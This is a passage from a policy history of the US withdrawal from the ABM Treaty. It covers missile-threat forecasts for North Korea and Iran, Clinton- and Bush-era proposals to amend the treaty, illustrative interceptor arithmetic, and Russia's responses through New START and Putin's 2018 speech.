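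The agencies' record was better than it looked. In 1994 they had warned that North Korea was seeking an ICBM, and the Council judged in 1999 that they had been roughly right about when it would show a rocket with ICBM range. But they had picked the wrong rocket, and they had expected both Taepodongs to fly years before they did. The launch was therefore good evidence that analysts could miss important details, but much weaker evidence that North Korea could have a working ICBM within five years.

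### What came, and when

If North Korea and Iran had already decided to build ICBMs when the commission reported, its five-year forecast period ended in July 2003. By then, North Korea, Iran and Iraq had not tested an ICBM. Thielmann pointed out that none of the three had flown a missile even 3,000 km. The American invasion had also removed the Iraqi government, whose missiles had worried the forecasters.

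North Korea had not flown the Taepodong-2 either, though most of the Council's analysts had expected a test in 1999 "unless delayed for political reasons". North Korea did delay for political reasons, announcing a halt to long-range tests in September 1999, the month the estimate came out. It renewed the promise as late as September 2002, three months after the treaty ended.

North Korea broke its halt on long-range missile tests in July 2006, when a Taepodong-2 failed within a minute of launch. In December 2012 a related rocket put a satellite into orbit. The Hwasong-14, the first North Korean ICBM to work, flew in July 2017 and was a different design from the one the forecasters had been watching.

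The 1995 forecast, which Congress had harshly criticized, came true, as no new country had a missile that could threaten the 48 contiguous states by November 2010. GAO's complaint that the forecast was too confident still stands, because an overconfident forecast can come true. The Council was also wrong in 1995 about the Taepodong-2, which was not in service by 2005.

The 1999 forecast was less accurate. It expected a North Korean ICBM by 2015, but North Korea first tested one in 2017, unless its earlier satellite launcher counts. The forecast also said Iran would probably pose an ICBM threat by 2015, and Iran has still not tested an ICBM. The Council correctly expected Iran to test a space rocket by 2010, and Iran put a small satellite into orbit in 2009.

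### North Korea and Iran now

The missile threat from North Korea has arrived. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency said in 2025 that North Korea had successfully tested missiles with enough range to reach the entire United States. It estimated that North Korea had 10 or fewer ICBMs and would have 50 by 2035. By its estimate, China had 400 and Russia had 350.

Adams, in *Statement by Director, Defense Intelligence Agency*, told Congress in 2026 that North Korea had built a base that could probably store ICBMs and launch them with little or no warning. It had also displayed a new solid-fuel ICBM, a type that is quicker to launch. North Korea celebrates Missile Day on November 18, the anniversary of a Hwasong-17 launch in 2022, according to Valdés (2026), in *Pionyang conmemora su 'Día del Misil' en un año de más ensayos*. Zwirko (2026), in *North Korea appears to have tested ICBM engine*,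 concluded from satellite images that the country seems to have tested another long-range engine around this year's holiday.

Iran has no ICBMs. In 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency thought Iran could use its space rockets to develop a usable one by 2035 "should Tehran decide to pursue the capability", and that it could have 60 by then, more than North Korea. Like the Rumsfeld Commission's forecast, this one depends on a decision to build the missile, which nobody has seen Iran make. In 1999 the Council thought Iran would probably have an ICBM by 2015, so the forecast date has slipped by twenty years in about a quarter of a century.

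Politicians have not become more careful with such forecasts. In his State of the Union address of February 24, 2026, four days before the United States attacked Iran, President Donald Trump said Iran was working on missiles that would "soon reach" the United States. Three people familiar with US intelligence reports told Reuters that the reports did not support this claim (Landay, Pamuk and Slattery 2026). Sources told CNN that no intelligence showed Iran was pursuing an ICBM to hit the United States.

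On March 18, during the war, Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, presented the annual threat assessment to the Senate. She repeated that North Korean ICBMs can already reach American soil, according to ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026). She was vaguer about Iran than the 2025 estimate, saying it had technology it could use "to begin to develop" a usable ICBM before 2035, and that the agencies would revise this once they knew what the American strikes had destroyed. She also said that the missile program of Pakistan, which had not been on the list of hostile states in the 1990s, might one day produce an ICBM.

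Within days there were reports of a much longer Iranian missile range. Iran fired two missiles toward Diego Garcia, a US-British base in the Indian Ocean about 4,000 km away, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian officials demand Khamenei order ICBM development*. Both missed. Only the month before, Iran's foreign minister had said its missiles were limited to 2,000 km, according to This Was News' *News on March 21, 2026* (2026). In November a spokesman for Iran's Revolutionary Guards spoke of hitting targets 4,500 km away but gave no launch site or details of any impact, according to Gooya News' *سخنگوی سپاه از برد ۴۵۰۰ کیلومتری موشک‌های ایران خبر داد؟* (2026).

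Iran had apparently hidden a missile with about twice its declared range, which counts in the Rumsfeld Commission's favor. But that missile is still far short of an ICBM that could hit the United States. The Council calculated in 1995 that Iran would need a range of 10,000 km to reach North America.

Iran may now be closer to deciding to build an ICBM, the decision American forecasters have been waiting for. An Iranian army spokesman announced in October that Iran would extend the range of its missiles because of the conflict with the United States, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Iran Decides to Increase Range of Its Missiles* (2026). Members of Iran's parliament have urged the supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, to order an ICBM, which suggests that they don't think he has done so. American intelligence agencies believe, with low confidence, that Iran still has 1,500 to 2,500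 missiles of all kinds despite the war, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intel Says Iran Still Has 2,500 Missiles* (2026).

### False alarm or early warning?

Five years after the commission's report, Thielmann called it a "false alarm". He argued that the commissioners had been wrong about what North Korea and Iran intended, how fast they could build missiles, or both. He also argued that the commissioners had shifted attention from probable threats to merely possible ones and helped end a valuable treaty.

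The commission estimated how long a country would need to build an ICBM after deciding to do so, and never predicted one by 2003. Outsiders don't know when North Korea's leaders made that decision. If Kim Jong Un ordered an ICBM soon after he came to power in December 2011, North Korea had one between five and six years later, very close to the commission's estimate. A reader of Thielmann's article in 2003 might not have expected North Korea to succeed.

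Counting the five years from a decision to build the missile is fair up to a point, but it makes the forecast almost impossible to refute. A defender can date the decision to five years before a missile arrives, or say there was no decision if no missile arrives. The commissioners also wrote that North Korea and Iran were "even now" pursuing the means to threaten American territory, which suggests that the five years had already begun. On that reading, the forecast was about fourteen years too early for North Korea and at least twenty-three years too early for Iran. The commissioners' advice that the United States should not count on long warning holds up much better.

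If Thielmann was right and a missile defense takes eight years to build, the United States could have waited until January 2009 to give the treaty's required six months' notice and still had a defense ready in July 2017. Nobody could have known that in 2002, and a president who saw even a one in four chance of a North Korean ICBM by 2010 had good reason to want to start early.

But Bush could have waited to leave the treaty until North Korea resumed long-range missile tests. In February 2001 Tom Fingar of the State Department's intelligence bureau told senators that only North Korea could threaten the American homeland with new long-range missiles in that decade, and only if it ended its halt on testing. North Korea ended the halt in July 2006. If Bush had then given six months' notice and begun building a defense when it expired, the defense would have been ready in early 2015, more than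 two years before the Hwasong-14 flew. The risk was that the Taepodong-2 might have worked on its first flight, which would have left the country undefended for eight and a half years.

On the reading more favorable to the commission, Bush used the time well, because North Korea, one of the three countries, was on its way to an ICBM. But this justifies a narrower exit than the one he announced, since North Korea's progress does not support the claim about terrorists with missiles. The National Intelligence Council had written in 1999 that ways of delivering a weapon without an ICBM "might be the means of choice for terrorists".

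North Korea's success in 2017 also does not show that anything had already jeopardized American supreme interests in 2001, as Article XV required for withdrawal. When Bush gave notice, North Korea had attempted one satellite launch, which failed, and had never flown its larger rocket. It was also still keeping its promise not to test.

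## Could the United States have defended itself against small states inside the treaty?

Even if Bush was right to start early on a defense against North Korea, he may not have needed to leave the treaty to build one. The treaty as written ruled out a defense of the whole country against ICBMs, whoever fired them. But the two parties could amend it, and under President Bill Clinton, American and Russian officials had spent nearly a year discussing an American proposal for 100 interceptors in Alaska.

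### Sentinel, a defense aimed at China

The idea of a light defense against a weak enemy is older than the treaty. McNamara announced such a defense on September 18, 1967, in a speech in which he also argued against a heavy one. The system, which the Pentagon named Sentinel, would cost about $5 billion over five years and stop the small number of ICBMs that Washington expected China to build. It might also stop a missile launched by accident.

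McNamara's case for a light defense was lukewarm. According to *$5 Billion 'Thin' Plan Approved*, a press report of his speech, he said that a Chinese missile attack would be "insane and suicidal", but that American planners had to allow for irrational enemies, which gave "marginal grounds" for such a defense. Bush made much the same argument in 2001 about tyrants who care little for their people's lives, although there was no ABM Treaty to withdraw from when McNamara spoke.

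McNamara also saw the main danger of such a system, warning that "pressures will develop to expand it into a heavy Soviet-oriented ABM system", as quoted in the editorial *The Wrong Race* (1967). Sentinel had a Soviet-oriented use from the start. Rostow (1967), in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson*, wrote that it would also protect American ICBMs against a Soviet attack "to a significant degree". Protecting missile silos is less alarming than protecting cities, because it helps a country retaliate without shielding it from retaliation, but a Soviet planner could still see that Sentinel was not directed only at China.

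Some people thought Sentinel would be most useful as something to trade. Time's *The Missing Card* quotes an expert at Rand, a California research institute, who called the decision to build it a diplomatic one: "We were missing a card. This is it." Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard in 1969, then accepted limits on American missile defenses in exchange for limits on Soviet ones in the 1972 ABM Treaty.

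### What the treaty already allowed

The United States could have put 100 interceptors back at Grand Forks, North Dakota, at any time without asking Russia. But the treaty allowed the site to protect only the region around the missile silos, even if its interceptors could fly farther. Russia might have overlooked a few interceptors that could also stop a missile bound for Chicago, but the United States could hardly have planned a national defense on the assumption that it would.

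The site was also in the wrong place. Interceptors in Alaska could better protect Alaska and Hawaii, the states closest to North Korea, but the treaty allowed no site in Alaska because it has neither the national capital nor a field of ICBM silos.

The treaty did not limit defenses against shorter-range missiles. The United States wanted these "theater" defenses for its troops and allies, especially after an Iraqi Scud killed 28 American soldiers in the 1991 Gulf War. But an interceptor good enough to stop a medium-range missile might also stop an ICBM. Article VI barred the parties from giving non-ABM systems that ability or testing them for it, but did not specify how fast or capable an interceptor could be.

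Russia accepted a dividing line at a summit in Helsinki in March 1997, after the United States agreed to a lower ceiling on long-range warheads in START III, a planned arms reduction treaty. On September 26, representatives of the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed two agreements, known as the demarcation agreements, that defined the line numerically. The Standing Consultative Commission's *First Agreed Statement* (1997) covers slower interceptors, and its *Second Agreed Statement* (1997) covers faster ones.

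| | Slower systems | Faster systems |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptor speed | Up to 3 km per second | Above 3 km per second |
| Highest target speed in tests | 5 km per second | 5 km per second |
| Longest target range in tests | 3,500 km | 3,500 km |
| Interceptors in space | Always count as faster | Banned |
| Does a system within these limits comply? | Yes | Each party decides for itself |

The limits on targets work because a missile that flies farther must fly faster. A missile with a range of 3,500 km reaches about 5 km per second, while one with a range of 10,000 km reaches about 7. An interceptor that has hit only slower missiles is unproven against an ICBM, and its owner could not rely on it to stop a Russian attack.

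The faster systems were more contentious. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*, Russia feared that the United States might use them against Russian strategic missiles. The two sides never agreed on which of these systems the treaty allowed.

These agreements would have helped protect Japan, and American troops there, from North Korea's medium-range Nodong missile, but they did nothing to protect American cities from an ICBM. They show, however, that the two governments could distinguish defenses against other countries from defenses against each other without naming those countries or choosing a design. The governments even agreed that the scale of each party's faster theater defenses should match the shorter-range missiles "confronting that Party". A similar rule for ICBMs would have tied the size of an American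 national defense to the size of North Korea's arsenal.

The agreements never took effect. They depended on a separate memorandum naming the successor states that the treaty bound. According to the Arms Control Association, the Clinton administration agreed in May 1997 to submit the memorandum to the Senate but never did.

### Clinton's proposal to amend the treaty

In March 1999, the Senate voted 97 to 3 for a bill making it national policy to deploy a defense of American territory as soon as the technology allowed. That August, Clinton's national security adviser, Sandy Berger, presented a plan for 250 interceptors at two sites, one in Alaska and the other probably in North Dakota, with the full system ready between 2005 and 2010. Strobe Talbott, then deputy secretary of state, describes the plan in *Unfinished Business*, an extract from his memoirs published by the Arms Control Association.

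To have its first interceptors by 2005, the United States needed to start building a radar on Shemya Island, off Alaska, in 2001. Government lawyers believed this would break the treaty, so the administration asked Russia to permit the Alaskan site and left a second site for later talks.

American negotiators gave the Russians a draft in January 2000. The text is public because the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* obtained a Russian version in Moscow and translated it back into English. The US government neither confirmed nor denied that it was genuine, but its main terms match Talbott's account. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Draft Protocol to the ABM Treaty and Associated 'Talking Points'* reprints it:

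- Each party could place up to 100 launchers and 100 interceptors in one area of its territory, with a radius of up to 150 km, for a "limited defense" of the whole country. This would replace the site that the treaty already allowed.
- Each party could upgrade its existing early-warning radars to support the interceptors and build one more ABM radar anywhere on its territory.
- The parties would exchange data and allow inspections, but only once the United States had installed its first interceptor.
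- After March 1, 2001, either party could call for new negotiations on "more effective" defenses.

The draft kept the existing treaty's limit of 100 interceptors but changed where they could go and what they could protect. Keeny (2000), in *NMD Double-Talk*, objected that it "would legalize precisely what the treaty was designed to prohibit". He was right about Article I, but the purpose of that article was to keep each side able to retaliate, and a cap of 100 interceptors would also have largely preserved that ability.

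The Russians were not persuaded, because they were considering a US first strike, a much worse case for them than a full-scale Russian attack. They calculated that the United States could destroy 90 percent of their strategic arsenal with nuclear and precise conventional weapons. Perhaps 100 warheads would survive, and an American defense might stop those. They worried that the United States could use this advantage to intimidate them in a crisis, even though they didn't expect a war.

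American officials answered that Russia kept its missiles on constant alert and could launch about a thousand warheads before the American ones landed. The arithmetic is sound, but the argument depends on Russia staying ready to fire within minutes of a warning. That readiness makes a mistaken launch more likely, and the American defense was meant partly to protect against accidental launches.

The two sides also disagreed about how quickly the system could grow. The Russians cared less about the first 100 interceptors than about the radars and satellites, because once those were in place, the United States could easily add more interceptors. The American paper argued that interceptors were the slow part to build, and that satellites and public budgets would reveal any expansion years ahead. This was less reassuring because, in the same package, Washington told the Russians that it expected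 the threat to grow and would then want more interceptors, more radars and another site. McNamara had predicted pressure to expand a light defense, and this plan already included expansion.

Clinton also faced opposition in the Senate, where 25 Republicans wrote to him in April 2000 that a single site "cannot effectively protect the United States" (Boese 2000, *Leaked Documents Detail U.S. ABM Strategy*). They also feared that a deal would rule out promising technologies such as lasers on aircraft and interceptors at sea. Thirty-four senators can block a treaty, and the signers included the majority leader and the chairmen of the two most relevant committees. One of the chairmen, Jesse Helms, called any amended treaty "dead-on-arrival".

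Putin had good reasons to wait. According to Talbott, the Russians figured that Al Gore would offer a quick deal or a delay if he won the election, and that Bush would not consider himself bound by anything Clinton had signed. Putin turned Clinton down at a Moscow summit in June, but the two presidents signed a statement that acknowledged a growing threat from the spread of missiles and allowed for proposals to make the treaty more viable. Within days, Putin told a German newspaper that the threats Washington usually cited did not exist, "neither today, nor in the foreseeable future".

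The American interceptor failed two tests in 2000. In January a sensor was faulty, and in July the part meant to hit the warhead did not separate from its rocket. On September 1, Clinton put off building the Shemya radar and left the decision to his successor.

### What 100 interceptors might have stopped

A simple calculation shows why the same defense could mean very different things to North Korea, China and Russia. The numbers are illustrative and do not estimate how well the real system would have worked. Suppose the United States has 100 interceptors and fires four at each incoming warhead, and each interceptor has a 50 percent chance of success, independently of the others. The chance that all four miss is 0.5⁴, or 0.0625, so on average one in sixteen of the warheads that the defense engages will get through. At four interceptors per warhead, the defense can engage only 25 warheads,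 and any beyond that will all get through.

| Attack | Warheads fired | Warheads engaged | Expected arrivals | Chance that at least one arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small state | 5 | 5 | 0.3 | 28% |
| China, around 2001 | 20 | 20 | 1.25 | 72% |
| Russia, at the level it proposed for START III | 1,500 | 25 | About 1,477 | Practically certain |

The figure of four interceptors per warhead fits the American talking points presented to the Russians, according to which 100 interceptors could destroy 20 to 25 warheads "in the best case" and 200 could destroy 40 to 50.

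Against Russia, the defense would stop fewer than 2 percent of the warheads. Firing one interceptor at each of 100 warheads could stop slightly more, but about 1,450 would still arrive. That is more than three times the 400 that McNamara cited for assured destruction, so a defense sized for North Korea barely weakens Russia's deterrent.

Analysts at the time commonly credited China with about 20 ICBMs able to reach the United States, each with one warhead. In the example, the defense stops nearly 19 of the 20 on average. Even one warhead getting through would be a catastrophe, and an American president could not count on stopping them all. But China could no longer expect to destroy more than one or two cities, and there would be a better than one in four chance that it destroyed none.

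American officials said repeatedly that they were not aiming the system at China, and they may have meant it, but their intent does not change the calculation. China also had no formal say, because the treaty had only two sides. Kirgis noted that outsiders could object to its termination only if they showed that the parties had meant the treaty to benefit them and that they had relied on it to their detriment, which he called "highly unlikely." So an amendment that satisfied both Washington and Moscow could still have left China with a reason to build more missiles.

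The example leaves out several things that could change these results a great deal, including decoys, which an attacker releases to draw interceptors away from the real warheads. If the defense can't tell them apart, it has to treat every object as a warhead. Suppose a small state fires five warheads, each with nine convincing decoys. The defense then faces 50 objects and can engage only 25, so on average more than half of the real warheads get through, instead of one in sixteen. North Korea would have needed to master good decoys first, and how hard that would be was disputed.

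The example also assumes that interceptors fail independently. But they share a design, so a faulty sensor of the kind that spoiled the January 2000 test could make all four miss. In the extreme case, there is a 50 percent chance that every interceptor works and a 50 percent chance that none does. Firing four interceptors at a warhead is then no better than firing one, and the expected number of warheads that get through, out of five, rises from 0.3 to 2.5.

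An American first strike matters most for Russia and China. If 100 Russian warheads survive, the 100 interceptors stop about 23 if fired four to a warhead, or about 50 if fired one to a warhead. At least 50 get through, which should deter any sane president. With 400 interceptors, only about six get through. The Russians therefore had reason to fear expansion, but a much weaker case against the first 100 interceptors. China was more vulnerable. If a first strike destroyed 15 of its 20 missiles, the original 100 interceptors would be enough to stop the remaining five, just as they would be against a small state's missiles.

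### Russia's counterproposals

Russia refused to amend the treaty but suggested other ways to deal with small states' missiles. Its most ambitious idea was a global monitoring system in which countries would announce their missile launches in advance. Countries that gave up missiles would get security guarantees and help with their space programs. In January 2000, the United States replied that it welcomed the launch notices but considered the security guarantees unfeasible. It also objected that helping a country launch satellites was hard to separate from helping it build missiles. That objection was correct, as the satellite rocket North Korea launched in 1998 had shown.

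Washington conceded that incentives had at least held back North Korea's programs. In July 2000, Kim Jong Il told Putin that North Korea might suspend its missile program if other countries launched satellites for it. Talbott found the offer "vague though intriguing". A deal in which North Korea launched no rockets of its own would have avoided the technology problem and required no change to the treaty, but it would have been hard to verify that North Korea was complying.

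Just before the June 2000 summit, Putin also proposed a joint defense, suggesting on American television that the two countries put an "umbrella" over the areas that threats might come from. Russian officials later hinted at a boost-phase defense, which hits a missile while its engine is still burning, before it can release its warhead and decoys. *Little Progress on ABM, START at Moscow Summit* (Boese, 2000) reports that the Pentagon thought such an interceptor would have only 300 seconds to find and hit its target, so it would have to be close to the launch site. William Cohen, Clinton's defense secretary, was willing to cooperate but said the technology was at least ten years away and could not replace a national defense.

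A boost-phase defense is attractive because it would threaten North Korea's missiles far more than Russia's, which are deep inside a very large country. But Putin was also insisting that the treaty "should not be touched", which was incompatible with building such a defense. American interceptors near North Korea would have to be on ships, on aircraft or in another country, and the treaty barred all three for interceptors that could stop ICBMs.

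In February 2001, a month after Bush took office, Russia gave NATO a proposal for a mobile missile defense in Europe. NATO's secretary-general, George Robertson, called it "historic" because it showed that Russia shared Western worries about missiles, according to RFE/RL (2001). But the proposal covered only shorter-range missiles, so it would not have protected the United States from an ICBM. Russia added little detail at a follow-up meeting in April, according to the Arms Control Association's *Moscow Provides Few Details on BMD Proposal*. The Congressional Research Service's *National Missile Defense* notes that many analysts thought Russia mainly wanted to win over American allies. That seems likely, since the proposal offered Europe a defense but did almost nothing for the United States.

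### Amendment or joint withdrawal in 2001

In 2000, Russia refused to alter "one word or punctuation mark" of the treaty. In 2001, it began to hint that it would consider amendments, but the United States, which had previously asked for them, was no longer interested. By October, the Congressional Research Service (2001) reported that Russia preferred to amend the treaty, while the United States wanted to replace it with a new framework.

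Bolton explained the American position to the Senate in July, in testimony reprinted in the U.S. State Department's *Bolton Says U.S. Seeks New Strategic Framework with Russia* (2001). He argued that "line-in, line-out amendments" to allow the next year or two of tests would not work, because the treaty fundamentally conflicted with the kind of program Bush wanted. He said the United States would try several technologies and "must not prejudge the mix of technical solutions" that would prove effective. The Heritage Foundation objected to a narrow exemption for the same reason.

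The failed tests of 2000 support this argument. Clinton's draft would have permitted only fixed, land-based interceptors, and if those had kept missing, the United States would have needed Russia's permission again to develop something else. Russia could have refused or demanded major concessions.

But Bolton said in the same testimony that the defenses would stop "handfuls of missiles, not thousands". So the administration knew roughly how big its defense should be, even though it didn't know the design, and size mattered most to Russia. An amendment could have limited the number of interceptors and left the United States free to test whatever it liked. The demarcation agreements had already taken a similar approach, limiting speed and range instead of listing approved designs.

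This solution would probably have been hard to negotiate. Interceptors on ships are harder to count than interceptors in silos, and a laser has no fixed number of shots. Russia might also have feared that free testing would let the United States prepare a large defense and then deploy it quickly. The administration did not want a long negotiation, and Bolton warned the senators against talks that "could extend indefinitely".

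The summer's meetings went badly. Putin asked for the "military and technical parameters" of the proposed defense, and the Americans answered that these depended on test results, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Russian Differences Remain On Missile Defenses, ABM Treaty*. A U.S. State Department transcript shows that a Russian journalist asked Rumsfeld for specifics in Moscow on August 13, because the Russian side said it had never learned what the United States disliked about the treaty. Time was also short, since the Pentagon planned to begin building a test site in Alaska in April 2002 and officials said the testing program would conflict with the treaty within months. Russia's defense minister, Sergei Ivanov, saw no way to settle something so complicated in "a couple of months".

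The United States instead wanted both countries to leave the treaty together. This would have been legally simple, because two parties can end a treaty between them whenever they both agree, without having to show that extraordinary events have occurred. It would also have spared the United States the blame for leaving alone. The bargain was a poor one for Putin, because he would have given up every limit on American defenses, and in August Washington was saying that it did not want a formal agreement on offensive or defensive weapons to replace them.

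AFP's *Putin Wants To Modify ABM Treaty* (2001) reports that, after the United States gave notice in December, Putin told the *Financial Times* that Russia had been "prepared for certain modifications of the treaty". The Jamestown Foundation's *Putin Takes High Road Over ABM Pact Withdrawal* (2001) quotes his complaint that "nothing specific was given to us" and that he had heard "only insistent requests for bilateral withdrawal". Rumsfeld largely agreed with this account. According to Boese, he said the United States had made a number of proposals, but admitted that "the better part of the year" had been spent looking for a way to withdraw together.

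Putin's claim is hard to test. He risked nothing by calling himself flexible once the treaty was lost, and the "certain modifications" he said he would accept might have covered a few extra tests but not a national defense. But he had a stronger reason to compromise in 2001 than in 2000. Talbott could not credibly threaten that Clinton would build the defense regardless, because Clinton might put it off for other reasons, as he eventually did. Bush's threat was credible, and an amended treaty would have preserved some limits on American defenses. If Bush had offered Clinton's draft again, with more freedom to test, Putin might well have accepted it. The United States could then have begun a defense against North Korea in Alaska without citing extraordinary events.

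## How did Russia respond, and what followed?

In March 2001, Vladimir Putin told the news agency Interfax that the ABM Treaty was like an axle with other security agreements attached to it, and that without it they "will automatically fall apart", according to Russian Life's *U.S. Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty*. When the United States gave notice nine months later, he said that Russia was in no danger.

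### Putin's statement of December 13, 2001

Putin replied on television the same day. The official text is in *Letter dated 13 December 2001 from the Permanent Representative* (Lavrov, 2001), which Russia's ambassador circulated at the United Nations. Putin acknowledged that either party could leave the treaty in exceptional circumstances, but did not say whether he thought these circumstances were exceptional. He called the decision "mistaken" but "not unexpected". He said it did not threaten Russia, because Russia and the United States, "as distinct from the other nuclear Powers", had long had an effective way to get past missile defenses.

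Putin also warned against a "legal vacuum" and asked for a binding agreement to cut each side's arsenal to between 1,500 and 2,200 warheads.

The Bush administration was delighted with Putin's statement, which gave Bush a good answer to the senators who feared an arms race. In its *Response to Russian Statement on U.S. ABM Treaty Withdrawal* (2001), the White House agreed with Putin that the decision posed no threat to Russia and promised to formalize the cuts in nuclear weapons.

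Other Russians were angrier. The Jamestown Foundation reported that General Anatoly Kvashnin, head of the General Staff, warned of "a new round of the arms race". Vladimir Lukin, a deputy speaker of the Russian parliament, complained that Russia had shared sensitive intelligence for the war in Afghanistan and that the United States had gone back to doing as it liked once it was winning.

Putin had good reasons to stay calm. The main one was that he was right that American defenses could not stop Russia's missiles. The United States had no working national missile defense in 2001, and even 100 interceptors would have stopped only a tiny share of a full Russian attack. He had also taken a political risk by siding with the United States after September 11, and a public quarrel would have lost him whatever he hoped to gain from it. Cimbala, a political scientist, notes that Putin refused to let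 the withdrawal derail further arms control or cooperation against terrorism.

Russia was also too weak to do much else. Many American analysts dismissed talk of a Russian buildup because they thought Moscow could not pay for one. Putin more or less agreed in 2018, recalling that after the Soviet collapse Russia had depended on foreign loans and its armed forces had been "in a sorry state". He thought this was why Washington had seen no point in considering Russia's opinion. If Russia was that weak, his calm in 2001 was poor evidence of how it would react once it had money.

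### One treaty gained, another abandoned

Bush gave Putin the agreement he wanted, against the advice of Cheney and Rumsfeld. The two presidents signed the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT) in Moscow on May 24, 2002. It required each country to have no more than 1,700 to 2,200 deployed strategic warheads, which are those on long-range missiles and bombers, by the end of 2012.

In *Nuclear Arms Control*, a report for Congress, Woolf (2003) writes that Russia had asked for definitions, counting rules and rules for eliminating weapons, like those in earlier treaties, and for a statement that American defenses would not undermine Russia's missiles. SORT contained none of these and had no inspection system of its own.

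The treaty required little of Bush, since he had already announced cuts to the same level in November 2001. Pavel Podvig, a Russian arms control analyst quoted in armscontrol.ru's *What was new on STAR Site?*, wrote in February 2002 that the Americans seemed to see the agreement mainly as a way for Putin to save face, and that they did not worry much about this because they assumed it was Putin's own business. Bolton had hinted that the United States could do without a binding agreement.

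On June 14, 2002, the day after the ABM Treaty ended, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 agreement that would have limited each side to 3,500 deployed strategic warheads and banned ICBMs with multiple warheads. Boese (2002), in *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II*, called the announcement "more symbolic than substantive" because SORT had already set a lower limit on warheads and START II had never taken effect.

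Russia had already tied START II to the ABM Treaty when its parliament approved it in 2000. The Arms Control Association's *START II Resolution of Ratification* summarizes the conditions parliament attached. START II would enter into force only after the United States ratified the 1997 demarcation agreements, and Russia could withdraw from it if the United States left the ABM Treaty. The United States never ratified those agreements, so START II had stalled before Bush took office.

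The announcement was also useful to Putin at home. The Norwegian environmental group Bellona (2002) quoted an observer who thought Putin was reassuring the military and the hard-liners that the Americans would not "roll all over us".

Still, Russia could now keep its old SS-18 missiles in service and, after some modification, put several warheads on newer ones. ICBMs with multiple warheads are a cheap way to counter a missile defense. If the defender fires four interceptors at each warhead, one more missile with ten warheads requires 40 more interceptors. Arms controllers had wanted to ban such missiles because an attacker might destroy all ten warheads with one or two of its own, which gives the owner a reason to fire early in a crisis. The Bush administration did not object to Russia keeping them, and its spokesman said the president was "not terribly concerned" about how Russia arranged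 its warheads.

### Defenses in Europe, with Iran as the reason

The disagreement became much sharper in 2007, when the Bush administration proposed putting missile defenses near Russia. Ten interceptors in Poland and a radar in the Czech Republic were meant to stop ICBMs that Iran might one day build. Ten interceptors could have done almost nothing against Russia's arsenal, but Russian officials suspected that more would follow.

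Putin offered to cooperate on missile defense in Azerbaijan, where Russia operated a large radar. Azerbaijan borders Iran, so the offer was a fair test of the American argument. A defense aimed only at Iran should work well from a place that is good for watching Iran and bad for watching Russia. Washington was willing to add the radar to its plan but not to give up the European sites. But Putin may not have been serious. According to a note in RFE/RL's *Putin's 'State Of The Nation' Speech*, an annotated transcript of his 2018 address, it soon became clear that Moscow did not expect the proposal to go anywhere.

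In 2009 President Barack Obama replaced Bush's plan with smaller interceptors, based on ships and later in Romania and Poland, that would first counter Iran's shorter-range missiles. A later stage would have had some ability against ICBMs, but Obama canceled it in 2013. Russia kept objecting even after that, which suggests that it minded American bases in former Soviet allies at least as much as the interceptors. The American ambassador in Moscow said in 2016 that Russia had walked out of talks on confidence-building measures.

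Russia had a better argument after Iran agreed in 2015 to limit its nuclear program. Obama had said in Prague in 2009 that ending the Iranian threat would remove the driving force for missile defense in Europe, and Russia's foreign minister reminded him of this. The United States replied, correctly, that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles, and it kept building the defenses. To Moscow, it seemed that the United States would cite an outside threat to start a missile defense but would never accept the threat's decline as a reason to stop.

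### New START and its warning about extraordinary events

Obama and Russia's president, Dmitry Medvedev, signed New START in April 2010. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and it provided for inspections. In the preamble, the two countries acknowledged that offensive and defensive weapons are related, and that existing defenses did not undermine either side's offensive forces. Russia had asked for the second assurance in SORT, but the United States had refused.

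The preamble did not limit what the United States could build next. *Ballistic Missile Defense and New START Treaty*, an American fact sheet, said that the treaty placed no constraints on current or planned missile defense programs. The closest thing to a limit was a ban on converting ICBM launchers into interceptor launchers, which the United States did not plan to do. The administration had to take Congress into account. *The New START Treaty*, a State Department document, likewise said that nothing should constrain American efforts to defend against "missile attacks launched by third parties".

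New START had a supreme-interests clause much like the ABM Treaty's, with the same phrase about extraordinary events. In a formal statement, which the U.S. Government (2010) published beside the American one, Russia announced in advance that these events would include a buildup of American missile defenses large enough to threaten its strategic nuclear forces. The United States replied that its defenses were for "limited missile launches" and regional threats, and that it would keep improving them.

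The United States had cited third-party threats as the extraordinary event that justified leaving the ABM Treaty. Russia now reserved the right to leave another treaty if US missile defenses grew too large, which it would treat as an extraordinary event of its own. Russia's condition was easier to check because satellites can count interceptor silos, but Russia did not say how many would be too many.

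Russia never used this warning to leave New START. When Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, he mainly blamed Western support for Ukraine. Russia said it would keep to the treaty's limits, but inspections, which had stopped during the pandemic, did not resume.

### The speech of March 1, 2018

By 2018 Putin was describing the withdrawal very differently. The Moscow Times' *Nuclear Weapons and Economic Woes* (2018) reported that he spent nearly thirty minutes of a two-hour address on nuclear weapons. He said Russia was building its newest ones "in response to" the withdrawal and to American missile defenses.

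Cooper, in *Russia's Invincible Weapons*, lists the six systems that Putin presented:

- Sarmat, a heavy ICBM
- a cruise missile with a nuclear engine
- an undersea drone with a nuclear engine and a nuclear warhead
- Kinzhal, a hypersonic missile launched from an aircraft
- Avangard, a warhead that glides to its target after an ICBM has launched it
- a laser weapon whose purpose he did not specify

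Several of these weapons would avoid a defense instead of overwhelming it. An ordinary warhead coasts through space along a predictable curve, so an interceptor can aim at a point ahead of it. Avangard can turn as it glides through the atmosphere, the cruise missile can fly low around the defenses, and the drone stays underwater.

In 2001 Putin had said that the withdrawal did not threaten Russia. Now he said that if Russia did nothing, the United States might one day be able to intercept all of its missiles. The second claim was about the future, so it did not contradict the first, but it was far-fetched. By 2017 the United States had 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. At four per warhead, they could engage 11 warheads, fewer than 1 percent of the 1,550 that Russia could deploy. Putin said in the same speech that all of Russia's ICBM systems already carried effective and "modestly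 priced" means of getting past defenses.

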